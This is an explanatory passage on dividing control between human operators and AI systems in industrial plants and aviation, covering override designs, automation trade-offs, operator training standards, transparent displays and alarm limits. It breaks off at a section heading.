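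Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar division for power grids and other critical infrastructure. They recommend that people approve decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure, and supervise steady operation with the ability to override the system. Where people are physically too slow, as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds, the system could act without approval or supervision, provided that other safeguards contain it. People would still set the goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one installation to use several of these arrangements at once.

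Approval gives the operator a chance to catch an error before it takes effect, and it keeps the operator practised at deciding. Approval fails if the requests come too often. A crew can manage one decision every 15 minutes, as at Yokkaichi, but a system that proposed a change every ten seconds would soon have operators pressing "accept" without looking. An operator who only chooses from a list of options will also miss the best one if the list leaves it out.

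A veto saves the operator from having to approve each action and avoids delay, but it protects the process only if the operator can judge the action in time. A 20-second countdown doesn't help an operator who needs two minutes to check. A veto also gives no protection if the AI acts at once and the action can't be reversed.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked on a simulated weapons task alongside other duties. In one condition, a computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. This task is very different from running a refinery, but the result suggests that a small active role can help people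 stay attentive.

### Traded control

With traded control, everyone can know who is responsible for a task at any moment, and neither party has to work around the other's inputs. The handover is the weak point and needs its own planning. Each party may leave the task to the other, as when the Asiana crew wrongly assumed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, and an operator who has been out of the task for an hour may not know the state of the process.

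Someone or something also has to decide when to trade control. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, covers three ways of doing this. In *static* automation, the division of tasks stays the same unless the pilot switches a function on or off. In *adaptable* automation, the pilot can adjust how much the system does. This keeps the pilot in charge but adds a task, often just when the pilot is busiest. In *adaptive* automation, the system makes the change itself, based on the phase of flight or signs of the pilot's state such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements. It might take over tasks from an overloaded pilot and return them when the pilot has little to do.

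Adaptive automation could help most in an emergency, but it brings back the unprompted mode changes that Sarter and Woods described, so Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when control moves and why. The system may also misjudge the operator's state, for example by classifying intense concentration as overload and taking a task away from someone who was managing it well.

### Haptic shared control

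When an operator and an AI share control, each needs to detect what the other is doing. *Haptic shared control* makes this possible through touch. A motor pushes the stick, wheel or lever towards the position the AI has calculated, usually harder the further the control is from that position. The operator can let the control move or push back.

Suppose the AI calculates a stick position 5 degrees to the right, the operator wants 10 degrees to the left, and the motor pushes the stick toward the AI's position with 1 newton of force per degree of difference. An operator who holds the stick 10 degrees to the left feels a push of 15 newtons to the right, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, and notices the disagreement at once. The aircraft follows the stick's actual position, so the operator can overrule the AI without having to find a switch.

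This method works only if designers get the force right. Operators will ignore a force that is too weak, while one that is too strong will tire or overpower them, which would break IFALPA's rule about strength. A steady push can also lead a relaxed operator into a wrong move. The method requires a control that the operator is holding, so it suits steering and flying by hand better than control rooms where people type setpoints.

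Researchers disagree about whether shared control is better than traded control, in which the human and the machine take turns. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the question in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. One of them argues that haptic shared control avoids many of the known problems of automation, such as lost awareness and skill decay, because the driver never stops driving. Another answers that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. They agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. Their conclusion is about cars, but it fits the general pattern that a machine can work alone most safely where little unexpected happens.

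### Blended control

*Blended control* combines the two inputs in software. The simplest version takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × operator input + a × AI input

Here u is the command that reaches the equipment, and a is the AI's share of authority, from 0 (the operator alone) to 1 (the AI alone). When both are trying to do the same thing, the average works well. If the operator commands a left turn of 10 degrees, the AI commands one of 8 degrees and a is 0.7, the aircraft turns 8.6 degrees left. Blending can also smooth a shaky hand or a noisy signal.

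Now suppose there is a thunderstorm straight ahead, and count left turns as negative. The operator commands 10 degrees left (−10) and the AI commands 5 degrees right (+5). With a = 0.7:

u = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (+5) = −3 + 3.5 = +0.5

Averaging two reasonable plans can produce a result worse than either. For example, an operator and an AI might steer an aircraft in opposite directions to avoid a storm. Either turn might have worked, but the average turns the aircraft only half a degree to the right, and it flies on towards the storm. The operator also sees almost no response to a firm command and may suspect a broken control.

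Making larger inputs does not help the operator much. To turn 10 degrees left while the AI holds its input at +5, the operator would have to command 45 degrees left. If the software then reduced the AI's share to 0.2, the operator's inputs would suddenly have nearly three times as much effect. An operator used to making large inputs would overcorrect, and Bainbridge's point about knowing how large a correction to make would apply even to a skilled operator.

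To limit the damage, the software can stop blending when the two inputs differ by more than a set amount, warn the operator, and give the task to the party the designers chose beforehand. A firm push by the operator can also reduce a to zero, which turns blending into a proper override, and the display can show the value of a at all times. Airbus airliners deal with a similar problem between two pilots. The computers add the pilots' sidestick inputs, but a voice warns of "dual input" and each pilot has a button that cuts out the other stick.

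EASA avoids the conflict by requiring that a task belong to either the user or the AI, never to both at the same time. In its example of a shared descent, the AI manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. This is shared control because both act on the aircraft at the same time, but their commands are not averaged. Their actions still affect each other, because when the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows and the AI has to add thrust. A crew has to practise that interaction even though each task has one owner.

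### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more within a stage or took over later stages, such as deciding and acting. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when two rankings match completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

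Performance tended to be better with more automation as long as the automation worked (a tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but worse when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, though results varied between experiments. Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees have further to fall.

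The drawback looked greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that made this change, the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over by hand. Only two of the six measured the second figure, so it should be treated with caution. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that if a return to manual control is a serious concern, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no degree of automation that brought benefits without any drawback.

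Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent about twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, doubt that this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that 14 of the 18 experiments had used students and that many of the tasks needed only a few hours of training. They compared these with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full plant simulator with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation did not significantly change routine performance or workload, and the operators' situation awareness improved. Those results did not cover the return to manual control.

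A fuller report, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), concluded that the predicted trade-off was missing. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that aspects of the simulation, measures and results were too weak to support that conclusion.

Several differences might explain the disagreement:

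- Licensed operators know the plant well enough to notice when something is wrong, and students may know only what the automation shows them.
- Automating a written procedure is unusual. The operators already know the steps, so watching software carry them out may help them to follow the process. A learned model has no such script.
- The failures may have differed in how much the operators had to do by hand afterwards.
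- Studies with professionals are expensive and therefore small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

The two sets of experiments differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference matters. An organisation installing a learned model should not assume that its experts are immune, because its AI does not follow a familiar procedure and the most important case, taking over after a failure, has the least evidence from professionals. The organisation can measure how well its own operators handle that case.

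Jamieson and Skraaning also object that ranking whole systems by level is of little use to people who build or run them. They cite several airlines that gave pilots strict definitions of automation levels and later dropped the definitions. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on and off separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This counts against choosing one level for a whole plant. It is a weaker objection to considering each function separately, as long as designers use the four stages as a checklist and do not expect them to predict how people will perform.

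### The dispute over authority

People in aviation also disagree about whether AI should have any authority. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, takes the strictest position. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it maintains that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, from December 2025, ECA and IFALPA say that an AI system should only present options, along with how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot would then choose one, or none, and start the action. The two groups argue that sharing decisions between pilot and AI would make liability unclear, and that pilots might then act to protect themselves when something else would be safer.

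Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, agrees that pilots remain responsible for the flight even when they delegate authority to automation, which they can later take back (conference talk reported in Aerospace America, 2026). She objects to the usual arrangement, in which the automation runs on its own and a person watches for a rare failure, a kind of monitoring that Bainbridge also thought people do badly. She wants teams in which human and machine depend on each other. The machine would announce what it is doing and why, recognise when it is near its limits, and ask for help. It could take over dull work such as routine radio calls, while pilots would keep flying.

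Pritchett also defends what pilots contribute. She said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. Anyone who allocated tasks based only on accident reports would overlook this work.

EASA's guidance allows more than the ECA would, since a Level 2B system can act without prior approval. A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be at a remote site or absent. Unlike the 2024 version, it also covers reinforcement learning, the technique used at Yokkaichi. Airline pilots may not work with such systems soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

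All three positions let the operator overrule the AI, but they differ on whether it may start an action without being told to. Each has a weakness. The ECA's rule makes it clear who decided, but a pilot who accepts nearly every suggestion is the sole decision-maker only formally, and Bainbridge's doubts about approving a computer's decisions apply. The rule also suits choosing a diversion airport much better than controlling a valve that needs constant adjustment. The approach from Pritchett's team depends on an AI that can detect when a situation is beyond its abilities, which learned models often cannot do. EASA's approach depends on an operator who can intervene in practice. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

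The evidence does not settle this for every function. The ECA's rule is a sensible default when a wrong action would be hard to reverse and there is time to think. For frequent, small and reversible adjustments, tight limits and a good override probably protect the process better than many hurried approvals.

### Applying the method to the column

In the invented column, the AI cut the steam by 4 percent when a new feed called for more heat, and the operator had 12 minutes to put this right before the trip. Here is a better allocation for one function, setting the steam flow:

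| Stage | AI | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the sensors | Sees the same measurements directly, without the AI's processing |
| Analysis | Predicts how much heat the column needs | Checks whether the temperature at the bottom of the column is rising or falling |
| Decision | Chooses changes of up to 1 percent in any 15 minutes, within the 5 percent band | Approves or rejects anything larger; decides whether to shut down |
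| Action | Enters the new setpoint | Can replace the setpoint or switch the AI off |

The AI now makes small changes unless the operator vetoes them, but needs approval for large ones. When the feed changes, the AI cuts the steam by 1 percent and requests approval for the remaining 3 percent. If the request appears after one minute and the operator takes two minutes to check it, nine minutes are left to correct the steam. The falling temperature at the bottom suggests that the column needs more heat, so the operator rejects the cut. If the operator doesn't answer, the steam stays where it is, which doesn't fix the problem but avoids making it worse.

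The 1 percent limit is a guess that the plant would have to test. Six requests in a shift would be reasonable, but with sixty the operator would probably start approving them automatically. The engineers should then raise the limit or improve the model.

However, requiring approval does not help when the AI wrongly does nothing, because it then makes no request. The operator could check the column on a schedule, but suppose a correction takes five minutes, so that the operator has to notice a disturbance within seven. A check every 30 minutes would catch it that early only about 23 percent of the time (7 divided by 30). A check every ten minutes would raise this to 70 percent but would require 72 checks in a 12-hour shift. It makes more sense to use a conventional software alarm that sounds if the bottom temperature falls for two minutes and the steam has not increased. The alarm does not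 depend on the AI, and an engineer can explain exactly when it will sound.

The override is a single switch that turns the AI off. It leaves every setpoint where it is, because a sudden return to the engineers' values could upset the column again. The screen marks the setpoints that differ from those values. In this example, the steam stays 1 percent low until the operator enters a new figure. The AI cannot switch itself back on. If the operator types a steam setpoint while the AI is running, the operator's figure completely replaces the AI's, and the AI does not adjust the steam again until the operator hands back control of it.

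The AI still makes some decisions by itself, so the system remains at Level 2B on EASA's scale. But the operator's job now includes judging a request for more or less steam within a couple of minutes, using the temperature and flow readings.

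## Working out the skills operators need

Under the new allocation, the column's operator judges the AI's larger requests, deals with disturbances the AI misses, and switches it off when necessary. This description is still too vague to train for. Someone has to work out which readings the operator should check, what they mean, how quickly the operator has to act, and how an examiner could tell that a trainee can do the job.

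### Analysing the tasks

The usual method is *task analysis*, in which an analyst breaks a job into smaller tasks until each is specific enough to teach. In the 1960s the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed a version for jobs such as process control. The analyst multiplies the chance of an error in a task by the severity of its consequences, and stops breaking the task down once the result is acceptably small. An analyst would usually stop at acknowledging an alarm, but would break down the decision whether to reject a proposed steam cut.

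A supervisor's tasks change with the state of the AI, so the analyst should go through each function with the AI working normally, with it running in a degraded state, and with it off. For each state the analyst writes down the decision, the cues that should prompt it, and the time available. For the steam flow, the result might look like this:

| State | Situation | Cues | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
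| Normal | The AI asks to change the steam by more than 1 percent | Temperature at the bottom of the column; feed flow | Approve or reject | About two minutes |
| Degraded | The AI is running, but the bottom thermometer has stuck | The bottom reading stays flat while the temperature higher up changes | Take over the steam and report the thermometer | Seven minutes, if a disturbance has begun |
| Failed | The AI switches off during a disturbance | "AI off" on the screen; the marked setpoints | Correct the steam by hand or shut down | Whatever is left of the seven minutes |

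The seven minutes are the 12 before the trip minus the five that a correction takes.

The degraded state reveals a design gap, because the AI, the operator and the backup alarm all rely on the bottom thermometer. If it sticks, the AI may not react and the alarm won't sound. The operator would have to check the reading almost constantly to notice within seven minutes that it was flat. It would be better for conventional software to compare the two thermometers and raise an alert when they disagree. The operator would then need to work out which one is wrong, which is a more realistic skill. Task analysis can therefore change the equipment as well as the training, so it should start before the design is final.

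Cues are the hardest part to find, because experienced people often can't list the ones they use. In the 1980s Gary Klein and colleagues developed the *critical decision method*, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a real incident several times and asks what the expert noticed, expected and considered doing. Operators have no incidents to recall with a new AI, but a trial in which it only gives advice, like the six months at Yokkaichi, can supply some. The plant would record every recommendation that operators rejected and ask them that day which reading made them doubt it.

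### Writing standards an examiner can observe

A usable standard gives a situation, an action and a limit. For example, when the AI requests less steam while the bottom temperature is falling, the operator rejects the request within two minutes and names the reading they based the decision on. The time limit should be based on the process, not on how quickly trainees usually respond. "Understands the column" is a poor standard because two examiners could disagree about whether a trainee meets it.

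The test also has to include requests that deserve approval, since otherwise a trainee could pass by rejecting everything. And it needs enough cases. If it has only five bad requests, an operator who catches 80 percent of bad requests would catch all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Four groups of skills

Such an analysis produces four groups of skills, and a training programme that leaves one out will have a predictable weakness.

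Operators need to know how the column responds to changes in feed, heat and pressure, and how long each response takes. This knowledge is their main protection against AI errors that nobody has catalogued, because it lets them see that the column is getting too cold even if they don't know why the AI cut the steam. The knowledge also has to be correct. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed a rule about water level that did not hold with a valve stuck open.

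Operators need to know the AI's operating domain and typical errors. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a prototype, examined by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, that predicts when a landing approach will become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. The developers had trained it on Airbus A320 flights from particular airlines and airports, and their data did not fully cover the effects of aircraft weight, weather and airport elevation on approach speed. A pilot who knows this has a reason to check the prediction more carefully in a heavy aircraft at a high airport. The authority also reviewed an assistant for air traffic controllers, which at that stage did not show how uncertain its forecasts were and could not detect *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Its users would have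 to compare the forecasts with the traffic that arrived.

Operators need **skill in monitoring and checking**, which includes knowing where and when to look, forming an independent estimate, and deciding whether a difference from that estimate matters. This skill is separate from knowledge. The Asiana instructor had warned his students about the autothrottle, but the pilot still did not check the speed. A later section covers how to teach checking.

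**Skill in taking over and coordinating with colleagues.** Airlines already train crews in communication and teamwork, which they call *crew resource management*. EASA proposes a counterpart for people working with AI and lists errors it should prevent. For example, when an AI replaces one of two people who checked each other's work, their checking procedure may no longer be effective. Colleagues can also discourage each other from objecting. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026), which draws on interviews at Turkish Airlines, reports that unclear accountability for AI-informed decisions can inhibit staff from challenging them, particularly in hierarchical settings.

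### How much machine-learning theory to teach

Most operators need very little AI theory. A topic belongs in the course if knowing it would change what they check or do. The mathematics of model training does not belong, because operators cannot use it at the console to work out whether a steam cut is correct. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European research project HAIKU, argues that pilots cannot follow an AI's reasoning, however much theory they know, unless the system explains its output.

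A few facts do pass the test. Operators should know that a learned model can be wrong with no fault in the software, that its confidence figures can be wrong too, and that an update can change its behaviour. Two more facts concern the particular system:

- It reads only certain measurements. Operators should know which ones, and therefore which false reading would mislead it and what it has no information about, such as a crew working on the condenser.
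- Its developers rewarded particular results. If they rewarded saving steam, operators should be especially alert for too little steam.

An instructor could probably cover these in a morning, using examples from the plant's own AI. The engineers who retrain the model need far more theory, and operators need to know how to reach one of them.

### How experience changes interventions

Knowing a system's habits can also affect when people step in. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 staff and doctoral students at two Australian research institutions to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour, including a planned failure in each tunnel. Participants could step in once per tunnel by marking a point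 for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

The participants were 11 novices, 11 intermediates and five experienced users, grouped by self-reported experience. Novices stepped in significantly earlier, usually after an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. The other two groups waited until closer to the planned failure, which gave the robot time to recover by itself. The robot also explored more after their interventions than after those of novices, who did not significantly improve on leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help.

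Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, intermediates 4.2 and experienced users 6.8. A trainee's confidence should therefore not count as evidence that they meet a standard.

These results are suggestive at best. Only five users were experienced. The statistical analysis treated 108 interventions as independent although each person supplied four, which can make differences between the groups look more certain than they are. The finding about timing is more dependable than the one about area covered, because the published statistics on area are inconsistent with one another.

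Experienced users seem to have learned how long this particular robot needs to recover on its own, so a plant should not conclude that good operators wait in general. Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but in the column it uses up the seven minutes. Operators of the column need to know how long their own AI takes to recover, and the standard should state how long they may wait.

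Jiang and colleagues suggest that designers could build robots that estimate an operator's expertise and adjust how much help they give, as an alternative to training everyone to act like an expert. That might suit a search robot, but in a control room operators would have to keep track of another change in the AI's behaviour.

### Supervising a task one has never done by hand

Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators raises a practical question: can people learn to supervise a job they have never done by hand?

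In a 1982 laboratory experiment by Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens, people who had first controlled a simulated system by hand were later better at monitoring it for changes in its behaviour than people who had only monitored it. Practice at monitoring did not help people who later had to control the system. But the task was much simpler than running a plant, and the experiment could not show whether longer training would have removed the difference.

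On the other hand, most control room operators today have never run a plant without automatic controllers, and they manage. But they still put individual controllers into manual during start-ups and faults, which gives them some practice that an AI might take away.

How much manual skill operators need probably depends on what they have to do when the AI fails. If the correct response is always to shut the column down, they have to recognise trouble but don't need to steady the column by hand. They do need some manual skill if they have to keep it running. Even recognising trouble requires a feel for how the column responds, which comes mostly from making adjustments.

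New operators can get that experience in a simulator before they work with the AI. Suppose they need to make 200 steam adjustments. Operators at Yokkaichi made one every 15 minutes when they worked manually. At that rate, 200 would take 50 hours, or ten in a simulator running at five times normal speed. Some sessions should still run at normal speed, or trainees will learn the wrong timing. The plant can then give new operators and former manual operators the same tests, with the AI on and off. If the new operators do worse only with the AI off, they need more manual practice.

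### What the published frameworks offer

In its concept paper, EASA asks organisations to adapt their training to AI, including by defining the competencies users need and changing the syllabus to match (provision ORG-07). It also asks organisations that operate AI systems to ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI (ORG-08). EASA wants general awareness training for everyone from top managers to instructors, examiners and inspectors, and suggests topics such as basic AI concepts, human factors, ethics and information security. In objectives ET-07 and ET-08, it asks applicants to identify new competencies and to assess the risk that users will lose existing skills.

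These provisions are a regulator's expert judgement. An organisation can use them to check that somebody is responsible for each part of the training, but it still has to work out what its operators should be able to do.

The HAIKU requirements are much more detailed, with 165 of them in eight areas ranging from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They draw on a review of human factors research that *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes as "inevitably somewhat subjective". HAIKU applied them to three prototypes: an assistant that helps a startled pilot recover, one that helps crews choose another airport, and one that takes over repetitive tasks in a remote control tower. Licensed pilots and controllers took part in simulations of the prototypes, but the trial of the requirements assessed whether the requirements gave design teams useful ideas.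 It provides evidence that designers can use them, but doesn't show whether operators trained with them make fewer errors.

Other proposals extend *competency-based training*, in which instructors assess pilots on observable behaviour instead of hours completed. Sarikaya and colleagues add a behaviour to each of four existing pilot competencies. Under communication, for instance, a pilot should clearly express disagreement with the AI's output. Under situation awareness, the pilot should recognise when the AI is uncertain or drifting. An instructor can't observe recognition directly, so the second behaviour needs rewriting as something the pilot does or says.

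*Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) comes closer to this by recommending that pilots say aloud how the AI's output differs from what they expected. It argues from theory and professional experience and has no performance data. The Turkish Airlines paper has data from documents and interviews but does not give the number of people interviewed. Most of the AI it describes helps with dispatch, crew rosters and maintenance, so its findings may not apply to someone who has to take control within minutes.

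None of this work shows that people trained to a particular framework supervise AI better. The frameworks work best as checklists for finding gaps in a list of skills drawn from an analysis of the job.

### Skills for the column's operator

Applied to the column, the method gives eight skills. The numbers are invented, like the column.

| Group | Skill | Standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Predict how the column will respond | For ten feed changes, says whether the column needs more or less heat; at least nine correct | Written exercise, then simulator runs with the AI off |
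| AI's limits | Recognise conditions outside the operating domain | Sorts 20 past feed and weather records, missing none that fall outside | Scored exercise using plant records |
| AI's limits | Know the typical errors of the current version | Names each known error and the reading that reveals it | Questions before a shift, repeated after every update |
| Monitoring and checking | Judge the AI's requests | Decides within two minutes; rejects 90 percent of bad requests and approves 90 percent of good ones | Simulator logs from several sessions |
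| Monitoring and checking | Find a false reading | Identifies the faulty thermometer within three minutes of the alert, using a third measurement | Simulator log and the operator's explanation |
| Taking over and coordinating | Correct a disturbance the AI has missed | Starts the right correction within four minutes of the alarm | Simulator log |
| Taking over and coordinating | Control the steam by hand | Returns the bottom temperature to its normal range without a trip or repeated overshooting | Temperature trend from the simulator |
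| Taking over and coordinating | Decide to shut down and inform colleagues | Shuts down once a correction can no longer work in time; tells the shift supervisor what has happened and what is under manual control | Recorded team exercise, scored by two assessors |

The limit is four minutes because the alarm sounds after the temperature has fallen for two minutes. If the temperature starts falling as soon as the feed changes, five of the seven minutes remain when it sounds, and the limit leaves one in reserve. A slower fall would leave less time, so the engineers would have to check the limit against several kinds of disturbance.

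The plant should test its best operators against the table before using it to pass or fail anyone. If they can't meet a standard that the process requires, more training probably won't be enough, and the engineers should change the alarm, the AI's limits or the time before the trip.

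## Designing displays, explanations and alarms

The column's operator has two minutes to judge each of the AI's larger requests. If finding the bottom temperature means opening three pages, the operator may spend most of that time searching. Training can't make up for this, so the screen needs as much design work as the training course.

### What the operator has to see

The screen for a Level 2B system should name who controls each function, because the operator may have taken over the steam while the AI still adjusts everything else. A single "AI on" light can't show this. Next to the names, the screen should say what the current mode means in practice, such as "AI can change steam without approval". Three Asiana pilots overlooked the word HOLD, so a mode change the operator did not make should stay highlighted until the operator acknowledges it.

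Knowing the AI's goal helps the operator interpret its actions. Cutting steam makes sense if the goal is to save energy, but looks like an error if the goal is to restore product purity. Knowing the AI's next action matters most when the AI acts unless the operator vetoes it, because the operator has to see an action coming to stop it.

Operators also need to know how much further the AI can adjust the process before it reaches a limit. Suppose the AI has cut the steam to 4.5 percent below the engineers' value, and the limit is 5 percent. The column may look steady, but the AI can cut only another half a percentage point. After that, the operator will have to deal with whatever the AI was compensating for. The screen should also show how close the present feed, pressure and weather are to the edge of the operating domain, which is a separate limit.

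The operator needs readings that do not pass through the AI. At Three Mile Island, showing the valve's measured position beside its commanded position would have exposed the stuck valve. The readings must also come from instruments separate from those the AI uses. If the AI and the screen both rely on one faulty thermometer, the screen will appear to confirm the AI's mistake.

### Ecological displays

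*Ecological interface design*, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, shows the physical limits of a process on screen so that operators can see when the process exceeds them. Suppose 30 tonnes of liquid an hour flow into a vessel and 22 flow out. The vessel gains 8 tonnes an hour, so if it has room for 4 more tonnes, it will be full in 30 minutes. An ordinary screen shows the two flows as numbers, perhaps on different pages, and leaves the subtraction to the operator. An ecological display, which the operators at Milford Haven did not have, might draw the inflow above the outflow on the same scale and join the two with a line that is upright when the flows match and leans further as the difference grows.

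The line leans whether the cause is a blocked valve, a leak or a bad decision by the AI, because liquid that enters and does not leave must still be inside. The method is therefore well suited to detecting errors that nobody has listed in advance.

Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays in 2008 with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. In scenarios that the written procedures did not cover, operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays than with conventional ones. When procedures did cover the event, the display type made little difference. A plant that can build only a few ecological displays should therefore build them for the parts of the process that its procedures cover least.

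Researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied the same idea to air traffic control, developing a display that shades the combinations of heading and speed that would bring an aircraft too close to another. A controller can see whether an AI's suggested heading falls in an unshaded area, and what the other options are, without knowing how the AI chose that heading.

Designers have to know the physics to draw an ecological display, and working it out takes longer than copying the piping diagram. The display also depends on its sensors, since a false flow reading tilts the line just as a real imbalance does. The operator may catch a false reading by comparing the line with the level gauge. If the line shows the vessel filling and the level stays flat, one of the instruments is probably wrong. But the display shows only the state of the process, so it will not warn the operator of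 what the AI is about to do.

### Layers of transparency

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed presenting an AI's behaviour in three layers. For a steam request, they might read:

- **What:** cut the steam by 3 percent.
- **Why:** the feed is warmer, so the column needs less heat.
- **What next:** the bottom temperature should stay within 1 degree of 118°C for the next five minutes.

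The prediction is especially useful because the operator can check it against what happens. If the bottom temperature is 116°C two minutes later, the AI has misjudged the column, even if its reason sounded sensible.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested these layers in 2016. Participants directed unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions. With more layers, participants made better choices about when to follow the agent, and neither their workload nor their response time rose. Participants had the outside information, so they could use the agent's reasons to work out what it had missed. Without that information, the reasons might not have helped them.

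Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments of this kind in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an AI's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of AI, and whether the transparency information appeared in the display people were already using.

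In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), Skraaning and Jamieson reported that licensed nuclear operators benefited when they could see what conventional plant automation was doing. The benefits did not clearly extend to a more autonomous agent, which more closely resembles a learned controller. The case for layers is therefore stronger when an operator has a specific request to judge than when the AI makes many small adjustments by itself.

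### Alarm priorities and limits

Neither method helps an operator who is looking elsewhere, so a plant also needs alarms. The usual benchmarks for alarms are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of engineering equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. "The AI has reduced steam by 0.5 percent" doesn't qualify, because the operator has nothing to do. To apply this test, a team records every proposed alarm's cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. This process, called *rationalisation*, removes alarms that need no response. The team then sets each remaining alarm's priority by how serious the consequence is and how soon the operator must act. A common target is about 80 percent low priority,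 15 percent medium and 5 percent high.

During normal operation, EEMUA 191 treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2 treats about six an hour per operator as acceptable and about 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage. At six an hour, an operator would receive 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about four of which should be high priority. Both documents also use ten alarms in ten minutes as a rough limit during an upset, and the operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

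These figures come largely from industry experience, and meeting them doesn't prove that the alarms are the right ones. They also leave out most of the interruptions an AI creates. If an operator averages five alarms and four AI requests an hour, the alarm count looks acceptable, but the operator is interrupted nine times. The plant should count both alarms and AI requests against the limit. During an upset, it could hold back the AI's less urgent requests until the alarms subside.

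Alarm priorities work best for problems that engineers foresaw and tied to a measurement. They don't help with a wrong steam cut while every reading is within its limits, so the column still needs its separate steam alarm.

### The Torino experiments

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino and partner institutions tested alarm priorities, on-screen procedures and AI advice in one simulated control room. As Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe it, the simulator represented a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and three screens. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and they had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

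| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | On screen | Yes |

All participants faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank, and they had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms while they tried to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

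The AI combined two models. One predicted the tank's condition for each of the next ten minutes and chose the action with the best expected result, often expressed as a range of values. The other, trained by reinforcement learning, picked an exact figure. If the figure fell outside the range, the software discarded it and showed the range. For the first fault, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour and the figure was 5.6.

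#### Faster responses, uncertain awareness

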